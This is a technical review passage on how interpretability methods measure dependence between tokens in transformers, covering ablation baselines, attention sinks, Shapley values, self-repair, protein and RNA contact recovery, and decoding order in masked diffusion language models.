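Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that when replacing words lowers a single trained model's confidence, the replacement clearly caused the fall, but chance affects its size. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. The score is the prediction for the word minus the prediction for the mask token. The mask token never appeared in this training,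 so its prediction depends largely on factors such as the random starting weights. Two models that learned the same thing about every word could therefore produce different scores.

They then compared five ways of removing random words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They assumed the method that lowers accuracy least keeps the model closest to its training data. The two best methods were replacing the words with the mask token and blocking all attention to them. Blocking all attention to a word amounts to attention knockout for every position in every layer. With BERT on film-review sentences, replacing a word's embedding with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token.

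Averaging over plausible words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it fills the gaps with natural text. The replacements may be misleading, since a plausible word can easily make a negative review positive. If so, both misleading and unnatural replacements affect accuracy.

Hase and colleagues address this by training the classifier from the start on both intact texts and copies with 50% to 95% of their words removed. This made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged inputs and almost erased the differences between removal methods, while accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 points. The training also lowered comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence after removing the selected words. On BoolQ, the words found by random search scored 55.8 in standard models and 31.6 in models trained on damaged text. Much of the score in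 standard models may therefore come from damage, although the two figures describe different models. The remedy requires training a new model, so it can't be used to explain an existing one.

This objection applies more to some interventions than to others. BERT is pre-trained on sentences that contain mask tokens, so adding one to a sentence doesn't create an unusual input. Other special tokens aren't interchangeable with the mask token. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that a baseline input of 100 mask tokens produced an output of 0.07, while 100 padding tokens produced 1.12. The ideal output was zero.

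Value Zeroing creates a state that training never produced, but only inside one layer. In BERT's layers, context also contributes much less than the residual connection, so removing one word's contribution usually changes the vector only slightly.

### What goes in the token's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a vector inside a model. Deletion removes the information the vector held. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state that no training text produced. They argue that only deletion should count towards importance.

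To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the vector with whichever constant harms the model least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(c = a)),\; f(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the component and $L$ measures how far the altered prediction is from the original one. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the constant $a^*$, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses for the constants it might equal, and $a^*$ has the lowest loss of any constant. Since $a^*$ contains no information about the particular input, any additional loss from zeros, averages or random vectors must come from spoofing.

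Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to ___", replacing the value of one attention head or feed-forward block at a time. Their reference was counterfactual replacement, which takes the component's value from the same sentence with different names, so most of the input stays natural.

| Replacement | Best constant's effect as a share of this effect (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement |
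|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average over the task's inputs | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random other input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

So almost nine-tenths of the effect of zeroing the typical component was avoidable. Zeroing also ranked the components differently, so rescaling its scores wouldn't correct them.

However, the best constant can understate dependence. If every test sentence had a plural subject, the least harmful constant for "pictures" would be a vector that encodes a plural subject. The measured effect would be close to zero even if BERT relied entirely on that word. The test sentences therefore need a balance of singular and plural subjects. Counterfactual replacement avoids this problem, but it requires a suitable counterpart for every sentence and doesn't remove information that the two sentences share.

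The choice of replacement value mattered less in other studies that removed a few important components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that it had identified as important for mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points when it replaced them with zeros and by 36.3 points when it used averages. Zeroing five random heads lowered accuracy by 6.0 points. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the components behind a prediction and found that zeros, averages and values from other inputs gave results within seven points of one another.

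But when *Through the Looking Glass* kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and only 3% with values from other inputs. Zeros also remove the components that work against the prediction, so the few that remain can look more capable than they are. In contrast, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components to maintain performance with zeros than with averages. Zeroing is therefore not consistently harsher or milder than the alternatives.

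The choice of replacement values can also change which measure performs best. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods did well when the test replaced values with those from another input, but much worse when it replaced them with zeros.

For Value Zeroing, zero has a less obvious consequence. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and the deviation from that average, and notes that zeros remove both parts while averages remove only the deviation. The same split works for value vectors. If $\mu$ is the average value vector in a head and $v_j = \mu + \delta_j$, then, because the attention weights sum to 1,

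$$\sum_j \alpha_{i,j} v_j = \mu + \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,\delta_j$$

The head's output includes the mean value vector $\mu$ regardless of where the head attends. Zeroing token $j$ removes $\alpha_{i,j}\,\mu$ as well as $\alpha_{i,j}\,\delta_j$, where $\delta_j$ is the difference between the token's value vector and the mean. A token that receives a lot of attention can therefore get a high score even if its value vector is exactly average.

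Attention knockout blocks a head's attention to token $j$ and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. Keeping the original weights and giving token $j$ that average as its value vector would produce the same output. Although knockout looks like pure deletion, within one head it is therefore equivalent to replacing token $j$'s value vector with an average.

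### Attention sinks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that we have no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model. Attention sinks are the clearest example. Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to them to do nothing.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this idea in LLaMA-3.1-8B. In layers 2 to 30, where the model has attention sinks, they multiplied the first token's value vector by a factor between 0 and 1, then measured perplexity on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell. If the first token merely absorbed attention, shrinking its already short value vector should have made little difference.

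They explain this by the direction of the vectors. The other tokens' value vectors tend to point slightly the same way, with an average cosine of about 0.2, while the first token's points slightly away from them, at about −0.2. Small attention weights on many irrelevant tokens can therefore add up to a noticeable component in the shared direction, which the first token counteracts. When they set the first token's value vector to zero in one example, the short head outputs all pointed in the shared direction.

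The rise in perplexity also has a simpler possible explanation. In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself. If every text begins with the same start token, that token's value vector in a given head is always the same, so it contains no information about the text. Later layers were trained with this constant present, and removing it may disrupt them as removing a bias term would. Cunningham and Muça Cirone mention earlier research that describes sinks as implicit bias terms. The two explanations are compatible, because a constant vector can also cancel the push.

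Replacing this value vector with its average over texts would change nothing, because the vector is the same in every text. Zeroing it, however, has a clear effect. Both results are correct, because the model's predictions depend on the vector being there but not on which text it came from. A high removal score for a sink is therefore not evidence that the target depends on the content at that position. The claim that sinks do nothing is reasonable if it is about content, but wrong if it means that the model could work without them. The attention weight on the sink does vary from target to target, and it determines how much attention is left for the other tokens.

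Ignoring sinks can also distort a test. Qwen3-8B relies on several sinks, but most of the scores that Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared rated them as unimportant, so removing the lowest-scoring tokens harmed the model early. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) similarly found that masking the classification token and the registers (extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image) in image models lowered performance so much that the paper left them out of its comparison.

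### When two words carry the same information

Redundancy leads to the opposite error. Suppose a model has to complete "Both pictures ___" with a plural verb. It gives the correct form a probability of 0.95 if the input contains at least one of "both" and "pictures", and 0.5 if it contains neither. Removing either word alone leaves the probability at 0.95, so each word scores zero, even though removing them together lowers the probability by 0.45.

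The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit between the two words. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, write this average over sets of other words in essentially this form:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ is the model's probability when only the words in $S$ are present. With two words, $S$ is either empty or contains the other word, so each word gets

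$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.95 - 0.5) + (0.95 - 0.95)\big] = 0.225$$

The two values add up to 0.45, the effect of removing the pair.

The exact calculation would take about $3 \times 10^{38}$ runs for 128 words. The usual approximation is to add the words in random orders and average the gains. With 100 random orders, each Shapley value in the example would have a typical error of about 0.02, and a text of 128 words would take about 12,800 runs. Most of these runs leave out many words at once, so solving the redundancy problem makes the problem of unnatural inputs worse.

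Xiao and colleagues avoid the runs altogether. For every token in a document, they store a vector that represents the text before it. To explain a token in the model's answer, they find the stored vectors most similar to the one at that point in the answer and predict the next token by a vote among the tokens that followed them. Computing the Shapley values of such a vote takes a number of steps that grows only with the square of the document's length. They report accuracy 11% to 23% higher than earlier methods on two datasets that test whether a method finds the source of an answer.

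But these are the Shapley values of the vote, not of the language model. The formula in *TokenShapley* can give a context token a positive score only if it is identical to the token in the answer, so "pictures" could never get credit for "do". The method is suitable for finding where a number or name came from, but not for measuring grammatical dependence.

Even exact Shapley values can't show how a model used redundant words. One model might take the plural equally from "both" and "pictures". Another might take it from "pictures" and use "both" only when the noun is missing. If the two models give the same probabilities for all four inputs, each word gets a Shapley value of 0.225 in either model, even though the second model didn't use "both" in the complete phrase. Telling the models apart requires a measurement inside the normal run or a single layer of it, such as Value Zeroing.

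### Later layers that compensate

Removal can also hide dependence when other parts of the model compensate for what was removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer in a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have explained the result.

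*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how removing single heads from Pythia-1B affected its output on a million tokens of text. For many heads in the later layers, removal changed the output less than their direct contributions would suggest, because the rest of the model partly compensated. Some of these heads were in the last layer, with no attention or feed-forward block after them. The final normalization probably explains the compensation there, because it scales up the remaining contributions when removing a head makes their vector sum shorter.

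*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) zeroed ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL and measured how the rest of the model compensated. The remaining components restored 0.97 logits of the model's preference for the right answer. Backup components that contributed more after the removal supplied 0.51 of this. Much of the rest can come from heads that normally suppress the answer and do so less once the zeroed heads stop promoting it.

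*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such a response doesn't need a special capacity for repair. Suppose a component adds 1 logit to an answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 30% of whatever the component adds. Removing the component lowers the logit by 0.7. Someone who expected a fall of 1 would conclude that the model had repaired 0.3, but the neuron is still following the same rule, and 30% of zero is zero. Replacing the component's output with an average of 0.4 would lower the logit by 0.42, so the paper describes different replacements as different doses. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that later layers also correct earlier ones in ordinary runs, on nearly all tokens.

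If the opposition was already present before the removal, removal correctly measures the component's effect on the prediction, and the component's direct contribution overstates it. If a backup component becomes active only after the removal, removal understates what the removed component did in the normal run. These studies removed heads, layers or directions inside the model, not tokens, but blank-out and attention knockout could cause similar reactions because their effects carry through to the prediction. Compensation in later layers can't affect a Value Zeroing score for a single layer, because the score compares vectors at the end of that layer.

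### Distances, layers and heads

A removal score also depends on how researchers measure the change. A few very large entries in BERT's vectors can dominate the cosine distance. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 1) and (100, −1, 1) have a cosine distance of 0.0002, but without the first entry the distance would be 1. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* therefore repeated its cue-word test after normalizing the vectors to correct for these entries, and found no noticeable difference.

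The paper's matching results with Euclidean distance are weaker evidence than they seem. For two vectors of the same length $r$,

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = 2r^2\big(1 - \cos(x, y)\big)$$

so the two measures put changes in the same order. BERT's output vectors have similar lengths, which partly guarantees the agreement. The distance based on rank correlation is a better check, because it uses only the order of a vector's entries. The paper suggests that the choice matters little because it compares each token's vector with an altered version of itself, not with other tokens' vectors.

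Removing a token in one layer may leave the prediction unchanged because another layer transfers the same information, as Geva and colleagues' results with narrow windows of layers suggest. Removing the token in every layer captures the whole dependence, but it also moves the later layers further from their normal state.

A similar choice is whether to remove a token's value vectors from all heads at once or from one head at a time. Value Zeroing removes them from all heads at once. If one head adds (1, 0) to the target and another adds (−1, 0), the two cancel and the score is zero. That is correct for the layer as a whole, but it doesn't show what each head contributed.

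Testing heads separately would reveal both, but *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes how easily such tests go wrong. One natural way to program them zeroes part of the attention output after the output projection has mixed the heads, so it doesn't isolate any single head. Accuracy can also miss a loss of confidence that leaves the predicted token unchanged. The paper therefore used log probabilities, and it compared its results with 1,000 random draws of heads, including draws matched by layer. Five heads had clearly larger effects than the random draws on sentences that hadn't been used to select them, but the evidence that they served one particular task was not robust.

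Controls like these are the best way to answer the objection that removal only causes damage, and they also work for tokens. A researcher can replace "pictures" with "letters" in one test and with "letter" in another. If BERT still gives "do" a higher probability than "does" with "letters", but a lower one with "letter", the disturbance from swapping a word can't explain the difference, because it occurs in both tests.

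### Do attention-based measures avoid these problems?

Attention weights and norms come from a normal run, so unnatural states don't affect them directly. The problem returns when researchers test these scores by removing token information, and partly returns when they use integrated gradients to include the feed-forward block, because that method starts from a baseline input of zero.

Norms also have a baseline, because the length of $\alpha_{i,j} v_j$ is its distance from zero. This length includes the shared average $\mu$, as Value Zeroing does, so a token with an exactly average value vector can get a high norm score. Measuring the length of $\alpha_{i,j}(v_j - \mu)$ would correspond to replacing the value vector with an average.

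Sinks distort raw attention more than they distort any other measure. The corrected scores largely solve this problem, but they can fail to show that the model depends on the sink. Any score that stops at the attention output also leaves out corrections by later layers.

Attention weights can't distinguish words that can replace each other from words that are needed together, but removing the words separately and then as a pair can. In "Both pictures ___", a head might give each word a weight of 0.4, which would credit both even though removing either one alone would have no effect. The weights might be the same in a sentence where the model needs both words, with a probability of 0.95 if both are present and 0.5 if either is missing. When either word is enough, the probability doesn't change if one is removed and falls by 0.45 if both are, whereas when both are needed, it falls by 0.45 in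 every case.

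## Tests on proteins and DNA, where the dependencies are known independently

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and experiments can determine which parts of the chain touch. RNA, which cells copy from DNA, folds back on itself and forms pairs of bases. These contacts and pairs are a physical record of which parts of a sequence depend on each other. Text has no such record, so tests on language have to rely on substitutes such as cue words. Language models for proteins and DNA train only on sequences, so if a measure of dependence recovers the contacts or pairs, it has detected a real dependency that the model learned.

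### Why contacts leave traces in sequences

A protein is a chain of residues, each of which is one of 20 common amino acids. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) count two residues as a contact if they are within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the chain.

Residues in contact constrain each other. If a positively charged residue touches a negatively charged one, a mutation that reverses one charge may destabilize the protein unless the other charge reverses too. Related proteins in different species therefore tend to show matching changes at positions that touch, a pattern called coevolution.

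Biologists used this pattern before language models existed. They aligned related sequences so that equivalent positions formed columns, then fit a Potts model, which gives each pair of positions a 20 × 20 table of couplings. The couplings separate direct dependence between two positions from correlation that arises through a third position.

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, point out that fitting a Potts model closely resembles training a masked language model. The usual fitting method maximizes how well the model predicts each residue from all the others, while a masked language model predicts several hidden residues at once:

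$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{j \neq i}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_M \sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{j \notin M})$$

Here $x$ is a sequence and $M$ is the set of masked positions. In both cases, knowing which residue touches the hidden one improves the prediction, so learning contacts lowers the training loss. However, a Potts model is fitted to aligned sequences from one protein family, and a protein language model trains on unaligned sequences from all families.

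### Reading contacts from attention maps

Vig and colleagues examined five protein transformers. For each head, they calculated what share of the residue pairs with an attention weight above 0.3 were contacts. The share for each model's best head was between 44.5% and 63.2%, whereas only 1.3% of all pairs in the data were contacts. They describe the analysis as purely associative, since it doesn't show that the models' predictions rely on these heads.

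Rao and colleagues turned attention into a method for predicting contacts:

1. Run the model once on a protein and save the attention map of every head.
2. Make each map symmetric by adding it to its transpose, because a contact has no direction but attention does.
3. Subtract from each entry $m_{ij}$ the value that its row and column totals would suggest (the average product correction):

$$\hat m_{ij} = m_{ij} - \frac{\sum_k m_{ik}\, \sum_k m_{kj}}{\sum_{k,l} m_{kl}}$$

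4. Combine the corrected maps with a logistic regression, which gives each pair a probability of being a contact.

The third step lowers the scores of positions that receive a lot of attention from everywhere, such as attention sinks. The regression in the fourth step learns one weight per head from up to 20 proteins with known structures, and a penalty pushes many weights to zero.

The usual test for a protein of $L$ residues is to select the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs at least 24 positions apart and calculate the share that are contacts. Rao and colleagues tested ESM-1b, an encoder with 650 million parameters, on 14,842 proteins.

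| Method | Long-range precision |
|---|---|
| Potts model, using ESM-1b's training sequences | 43.1% |
| Potts model, using larger alignments | 52.2% |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 38.1% |
| ESM-1b, average of the top 5 heads | 45.2% |
| ESM-1b, average of the top 10 heads | 49.4% |
| ESM-1b, regression trained on 1 protein | 50.6% |
| ESM-1b, regression trained on 20 proteins | 53.3% |

One labelled protein was almost enough to fit the regression, so it can't have learned much about contacts in general. It mainly identifies the heads that already track them. The labels still matter when comparing measures, because they determine how much weight the method gives each head's attention. AT2 also learns a coefficient for each head, but from the effects of removal rather than known structures.

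### Substituting one residue at a time

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, wanted a method that needed no structures at all. Their "categorical Jacobian" changes the input and records how the predictions respond:

1. Run the model on the original protein and save the logits $f(x)$ for all 20 amino acids at every position.
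2. Replace the residue at position $i$ with amino acid $a$, run the model again, and record the change in the logit of every amino acid $b$ at every position $j$:

$$J_{i,a,j,b} = f(x^{i \to a})_{j,b} - f(x)_{j,b}$$

3. Repeat for every amino acid and every position.
4. Centre the values around their means and make them symmetric. Then reduce the 20 × 20 table for each pair of positions to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and apply the average product correction.

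A protein of 300 residues takes 5,701 runs, one for the original and 19 for each position.

The procedure has an unusually good justification, because it recovers the couplings of a Potts model. In that model, the logit of amino acid $b$ at position $j$ is a constant plus one coupling $W_{kj}(x_k, b)$ for each other position $k$. Replacing the residue at $i$ therefore changes the logit by

$$W_{ij}(a, b) - W_{ij}(x_i, b)$$

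The second term is the same for every substitute $a$, so centring removes it and leaves the coupling minus its average. A transformer has no such table of couplings, and its response to a substitution can depend on the rest of the sequence.

Zhang and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, a later encoder, on 1,431 proteins. The categorical Jacobian had an average long-range precision of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a linear model fitted to alignments. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports replicating their findings.

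They also tried smaller changes to the input. Very small changes, whose effect a gradient measures, barely affected ESM-2's output. Larger changes gave more accurate contact maps, and replacing the whole residue worked best. The size of the change would make no difference in a Potts model, so this is direct evidence that gradients can miss dependencies in a transformer.

Another experiment showed that the dependence between two residues can depend on other residues. Zhang and colleagues masked a whole protein except for two touching 11-residue segments, then gradually unmasked the residues next to them. For the protein SusD, ESM-2 didn't predict the contact with 13 extra residues visible on each side, but recovered it completely with 14. One score per pair can't show this dependence on a third position. To save time, the team read the contacts from attention, so the experiment combines the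 two approaches by removing information from the input and using attention to observe the effect.

### Attention and substitution on the same proteins

Zhang and colleagues also compared the categorical Jacobian with ESM-2's contact head, which predicts contacts from attention maps after training on known structures. The contact head had a precision of 0.87, against 0.80 for the Jacobian.

Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, made a more detailed comparison using less supervision. He ranked each model's heads on 10 proteins with known structures, then averaged the corrected maps of the best 10 with equal weights. The 29 test proteins became public after these models' training data was collected, and none closely resembled a sequence in a standard protein database.

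| Long-range precision | Best single head | Average of 10 heads | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.396 | 0.459 | 0.369 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 0.347 | 0.463 | 0.369 |
| ProtT5-XL | 0.354 | 0.418 | 0.359 |
| ESM-1b | 0.340 | 0.348 | 0.289 |

For ProtT5-XL, an encoder-decoder, substitution scores measure the change in hidden vectors instead of logits. All four rows use the same 29 proteins, so they aren't four independent results.

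Reading attention was also about 150 times faster for a small version of ESM-2 and about 1,600 times faster for the 3-billion-parameter version. But both methods scored 30 to 36 points lower on the new proteins than on a sample of Zhang and colleagues' proteins. The new proteins may be harder, but some of the earlier precision probably came from the earlier proteins' similarity to the training data.

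Someone who only wants a contact map should therefore use attention, provided that a few known structures are available. The result is weaker evidence that attention measures dependence better. Thorstenson's own tests attribute the gain to choosing heads with labels, which the categorical Jacobian never receives. A fairer comparison would let both methods use the same 10 proteins, for example by learning which of the 400 entries in each substitution table to trust. (He also writes that Rao and colleagues got better results from an unweighted average of ten heads than from their regression, but their figures show the opposite, 49.4% against 53.3%.)

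The two methods also measure different things. An attention head can track contacts even if the model's predictions don't rely on it, as Kovaleva and colleagues found with heads that tracked meaning in BERT. Substitution measures how the predictions change when a residue is replaced. If ESM-2 has learned a dependency between two residues that don't touch, substitution should detect it, but the dependency will count as a mistake in the contact test.

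The two methods shared about three-quarters of their top-ranked pairs, and combining their scores did not reliably improve on attention alone. Thorstenson concludes that there is no evidence that substitution provides information about contacts beyond what the chosen heads provide. That conclusion doesn't extend to other dependencies.

Neither method worked on ProGen2, a family of protein decoders. On Zhang and colleagues' proteins, precision with the larger of the two ProGen2 models was 0.193 for the best single head, 0.112 for ten heads and 0.056 for substitution. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about decoders. Substitution has the practical advantage of not needing attention maps. *Long-context Protein Language Modeling Using Bidirectional Mamba with Shared Projection Layers* (2024) used it to get contact maps from Mamba, an architecture without attention.

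### Renaming the amino acids

Accurate contact predictions don't show how a model made them. *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (Batra and Keluskar, 2026) consistently renames the amino acids throughout a protein family, for example changing every lysine to a tryptophan, to test whether protein models rely only on coevolution. The same positions still change together, so a Potts model fitted to the renamed sequences should find the same contacts.

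Across nine proteins, the categorical Jacobian of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 kept 1.5% of its original top predictions when all 20 amino acids got random new names, and 65.5% when the swaps stayed within groups of chemically similar amino acids. The attention-based contact head gave a similar result, keeping 2.8% and 79.3%.

One objection is that ESM-2 learned from real proteins and can't adapt to the new names, whereas the Potts model can. Batra and Keluskar also tested MSA Transformer, which receives the whole renamed alignment as input, and it kept only 14.7%. But it was also trained on real amino acids, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. The results do show that these models don't calculate contacts from coevolution alone. They give no reason to prefer either attention or substitution, because both fail in the same way.

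### Base pairs in RNA

DNA and RNA have four letters instead of 20, and the rules for pairing are simpler. In RNA, A usually pairs with U and G with C, although G can also pair with U. If a mutation changes one base of a pair, a matching change in the other can preserve the structure.

Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, used substitution to map these dependencies in 14 models. They replace the letter at position $i$ with each of the three alternatives and record how the odds of each letter $k$ change at position $j$. The score is the largest change:

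$$e_{i,j} = \max_{a \neq x_i,\; k} \left| \log_2 \frac{\mathrm{odds}(x_j = k \mid x^{i \to a})}{\mathrm{odds}(x_j = k \mid x)} \right|$$

The odds of a letter are its probability divided by the total probability of all the others. If a substitution lowers the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.2, the odds fall from 4 to 0.25, a factor of 16, so the score is at least 4. A sequence of $N$ letters takes $3N + 1$ runs. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues leave the target visible, whereas Wu and colleagues masked the target word first.

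For 172 yeast transfer RNAs, short molecules with a well-known structure, the scores identified the base pairs almost perfectly. Substituting letters also worked better than masking them or using gradients. One likely reason is redundancy, which also gives value patching its advantage over Value Zeroing. If the G in a G–C pair is masked, the C still indicates that it was a G, but replacing the G with an A gives the model a letter that doesn't pair with C. The study didn't test attention maps, and Thorstenson tested only proteins, so it's still unclear how attention compares with substitution for DNA and RNA.

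For other RNAs, Tomaz da Silva and colleagues used RiNALMo, a language model trained on 36 million RNA sequences. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen contact scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that isn't one. The AUC was typically above 0.9 for most families. Contacts are rare, so this is less impressive than it sounds. An RNA of 100 bases has 4,950 possible pairs, of which perhaps 25 are contacts. With an AUC of 0.9, the average contact would rank below about 490 pairs that aren't contacts.

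A version of RiNALMo trained on known structures predicted ordinary base pairs better than the substitution scores did. For unusual contacts, which its labels left out, it had an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.80 for substitution. Using labels to choose attention heads also risks missing dependencies that the labels leave out, since it favours heads that find the kinds the labels include.

The strongest evidence comes from four previously undescribed RNA structures in the bacterium *E. coli*, which substitution maps suggested and chemical experiments on living cells supported. But the method may not work equally well in every model. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports that the categorical Jacobian is noisy in RNA models and that its own perturbation method gives a clearer signal. It also finds signs of memorization in common tests of RNA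 structure prediction.

### Dependencies that aren't contacts

Positions can depend on each other for reasons other than contact, and a contact test would count those dependencies as false positives. For example, proteins that switch genes on or off bind to short stretches of DNA, and a mutation anywhere in such a stretch can prevent binding. In the maps, these stretches appear as blocks in which every letter affects the others. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues also found strong dependencies between the two ends of introns, the segments that cells cut out of RNA. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* found both kinds of dependency by applying the same approach to a model that uses alignments.

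Some dependencies have no biological function. When Tomaz da Silva and colleagues inserted two copies of a random sequence into shuffled DNA, the model's predictions for each letter in one copy depended on the matching letter in the other. Models that predict six letters at a time also show artificial dependencies in blocks of six letters. The scores are still accurate in these cases, because the model's predictions do depend on those letters.

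A measure can also give a real contact a low score because the model hasn't learned it. Models trained only on the human genome showed almost none of the known base pairs in human transfer RNAs, while models trained on many species showed at least some of them. A low score for a known pair in a human-only model is probably correct, because the model's predictions don't use the pairing. Known structures are therefore most useful for testing measures on models that have clearly learned them.

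Substitution also differs from pure deletion in Li and Janson's sense because it inserts false information. It suits the study of mutations, where a new letter always replaces the old one, but it is less suited to measuring how much information a model took from the original letter.

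## Choosing which tokens a diffusion language model fills in first

Researchers usually measure dependence between tokens to explain a prediction that a model has already made, so errors in the measurement don't change the prediction. In masked diffusion language models, engineers also use these measures to choose which tokens the model fills in first, and a poor measure can therefore lead to a wrong answer.

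### Filling in a masked text

A masked diffusion language model starts with a prompt followed by a row of mask tokens, often 256 or 512. Each run of the model gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position. A decoding rule then selects one or more positions to fill in, and the new tokens become context for the next run. As in BERT, every position can attend to every other. Most of the studies below use two open models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion).

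Filling in several positions per run saves time but can cause errors. Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, give the example of two masked positions that should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. A rule that draws the two words separately will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time, even though the model's prediction for each position is correct. The dependence that gets lost is the total correlation of the selected positions $S$:

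$$C(S) = \sum_{i \in S} H(Y_i) - H(Y_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits given the text so far. Each position has one bit of uncertainty and the pair also has one bit, so $C$ is 1. When the positions are independent, $C$ is 0.

When the model fills in one token per run, the order shouldn't matter in theory, because multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the same joint probability in any order. In practice it can matter, because models make imperfect predictions and users often have them take the most likely token every time. Berrayana, Malon and colleagues (2026) show the effect on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles in *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They revealed the correct values of seven cells and checked the model's prediction for another. When the seven shared a row, column or box with that cell, LLaDA was wrong 1.0% of the time and Dream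 was never wrong. When they didn't, the error rates were 60.2% for LLaDA and 19.6% for Dream.

Another of their examples is a word problem about the cost of three pairs of shorts at \$16.50, three pairs of pants at \$22.50, and three pairs of shoes at \$42. The model filled in some results before the numbers it had to multiply, wrote 49 and 67 instead of 49.50 and 67.50, and got 242. When Berrayana and colleagues stopped it from filling in a result before the numbers needed to calculate it, it got the correct total of 243.

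The standard decoding rules select the positions where the model is most certain, as measured by the highest top probability, the largest gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, or the lowest entropy. Each measure uses only one position's prediction at a time, so it can't distinguish the "New York" case from two independent coin tosses.

### Decoding rules based on attention

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, use attention to avoid filling in dependent positions together. They reason that if position $i$ gives position $j$ almost no weight, the vector that predicts $i$ takes little from $j$, so revealing $j$ should barely change the prediction. The weights also come free with a run that the model needs anyway. At each step, DAPD does the following:

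1. Average the attention weights over all heads in the last 30% of layers, then over both directions: $s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{ij} + a_{ji})$.
2. Link two masked positions if $s_{ij}$ is above a low threshold, which starts at 0.01 on LLaDA and rises during decoding.
3. Rank the masked positions by the sum of their scores with the others, multiplied by the probability of their top token.
4. Go down the ranking, select every position that has no link to one already selected, and fill them all in.

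DAPD fills in highly connected positions first because this removes many links, which allows larger groups later. Once less than half of the text remains masked, it also applies a confidence threshold of 0.9.

Kim and colleagues tested the attention scores on synthetic data with a known structure. Each sequence had five random numbers $X_1, \dots, X_5$ between 0 and 2, and four sums $Y_i = (X_i + X_{i+1}) \bmod 3$. The true graph links each sum to its two terms and those two terms to each other, which gives 12 linked pairs out of 36. Across 30 small eight-layer models, attention in the last two layers separated linked from unlinked pairs with an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the first layer alone.

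This is good evidence that attention in the upper layers can recover dependencies, but the graph doesn't show exactly which tokens are safe to fill in together. A link means that two tokens depend on each other once all the others are known. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent while $Y_1$ is still masked, so they could safely be filled in together, but a perfect graph would link them and so rule this out. Conversely, two unlinked positions can depend on each other through a third that is still masked. Kim and colleagues accept this risk because they consider such indirect dependence negligible in natural language, which their test doesn't check.

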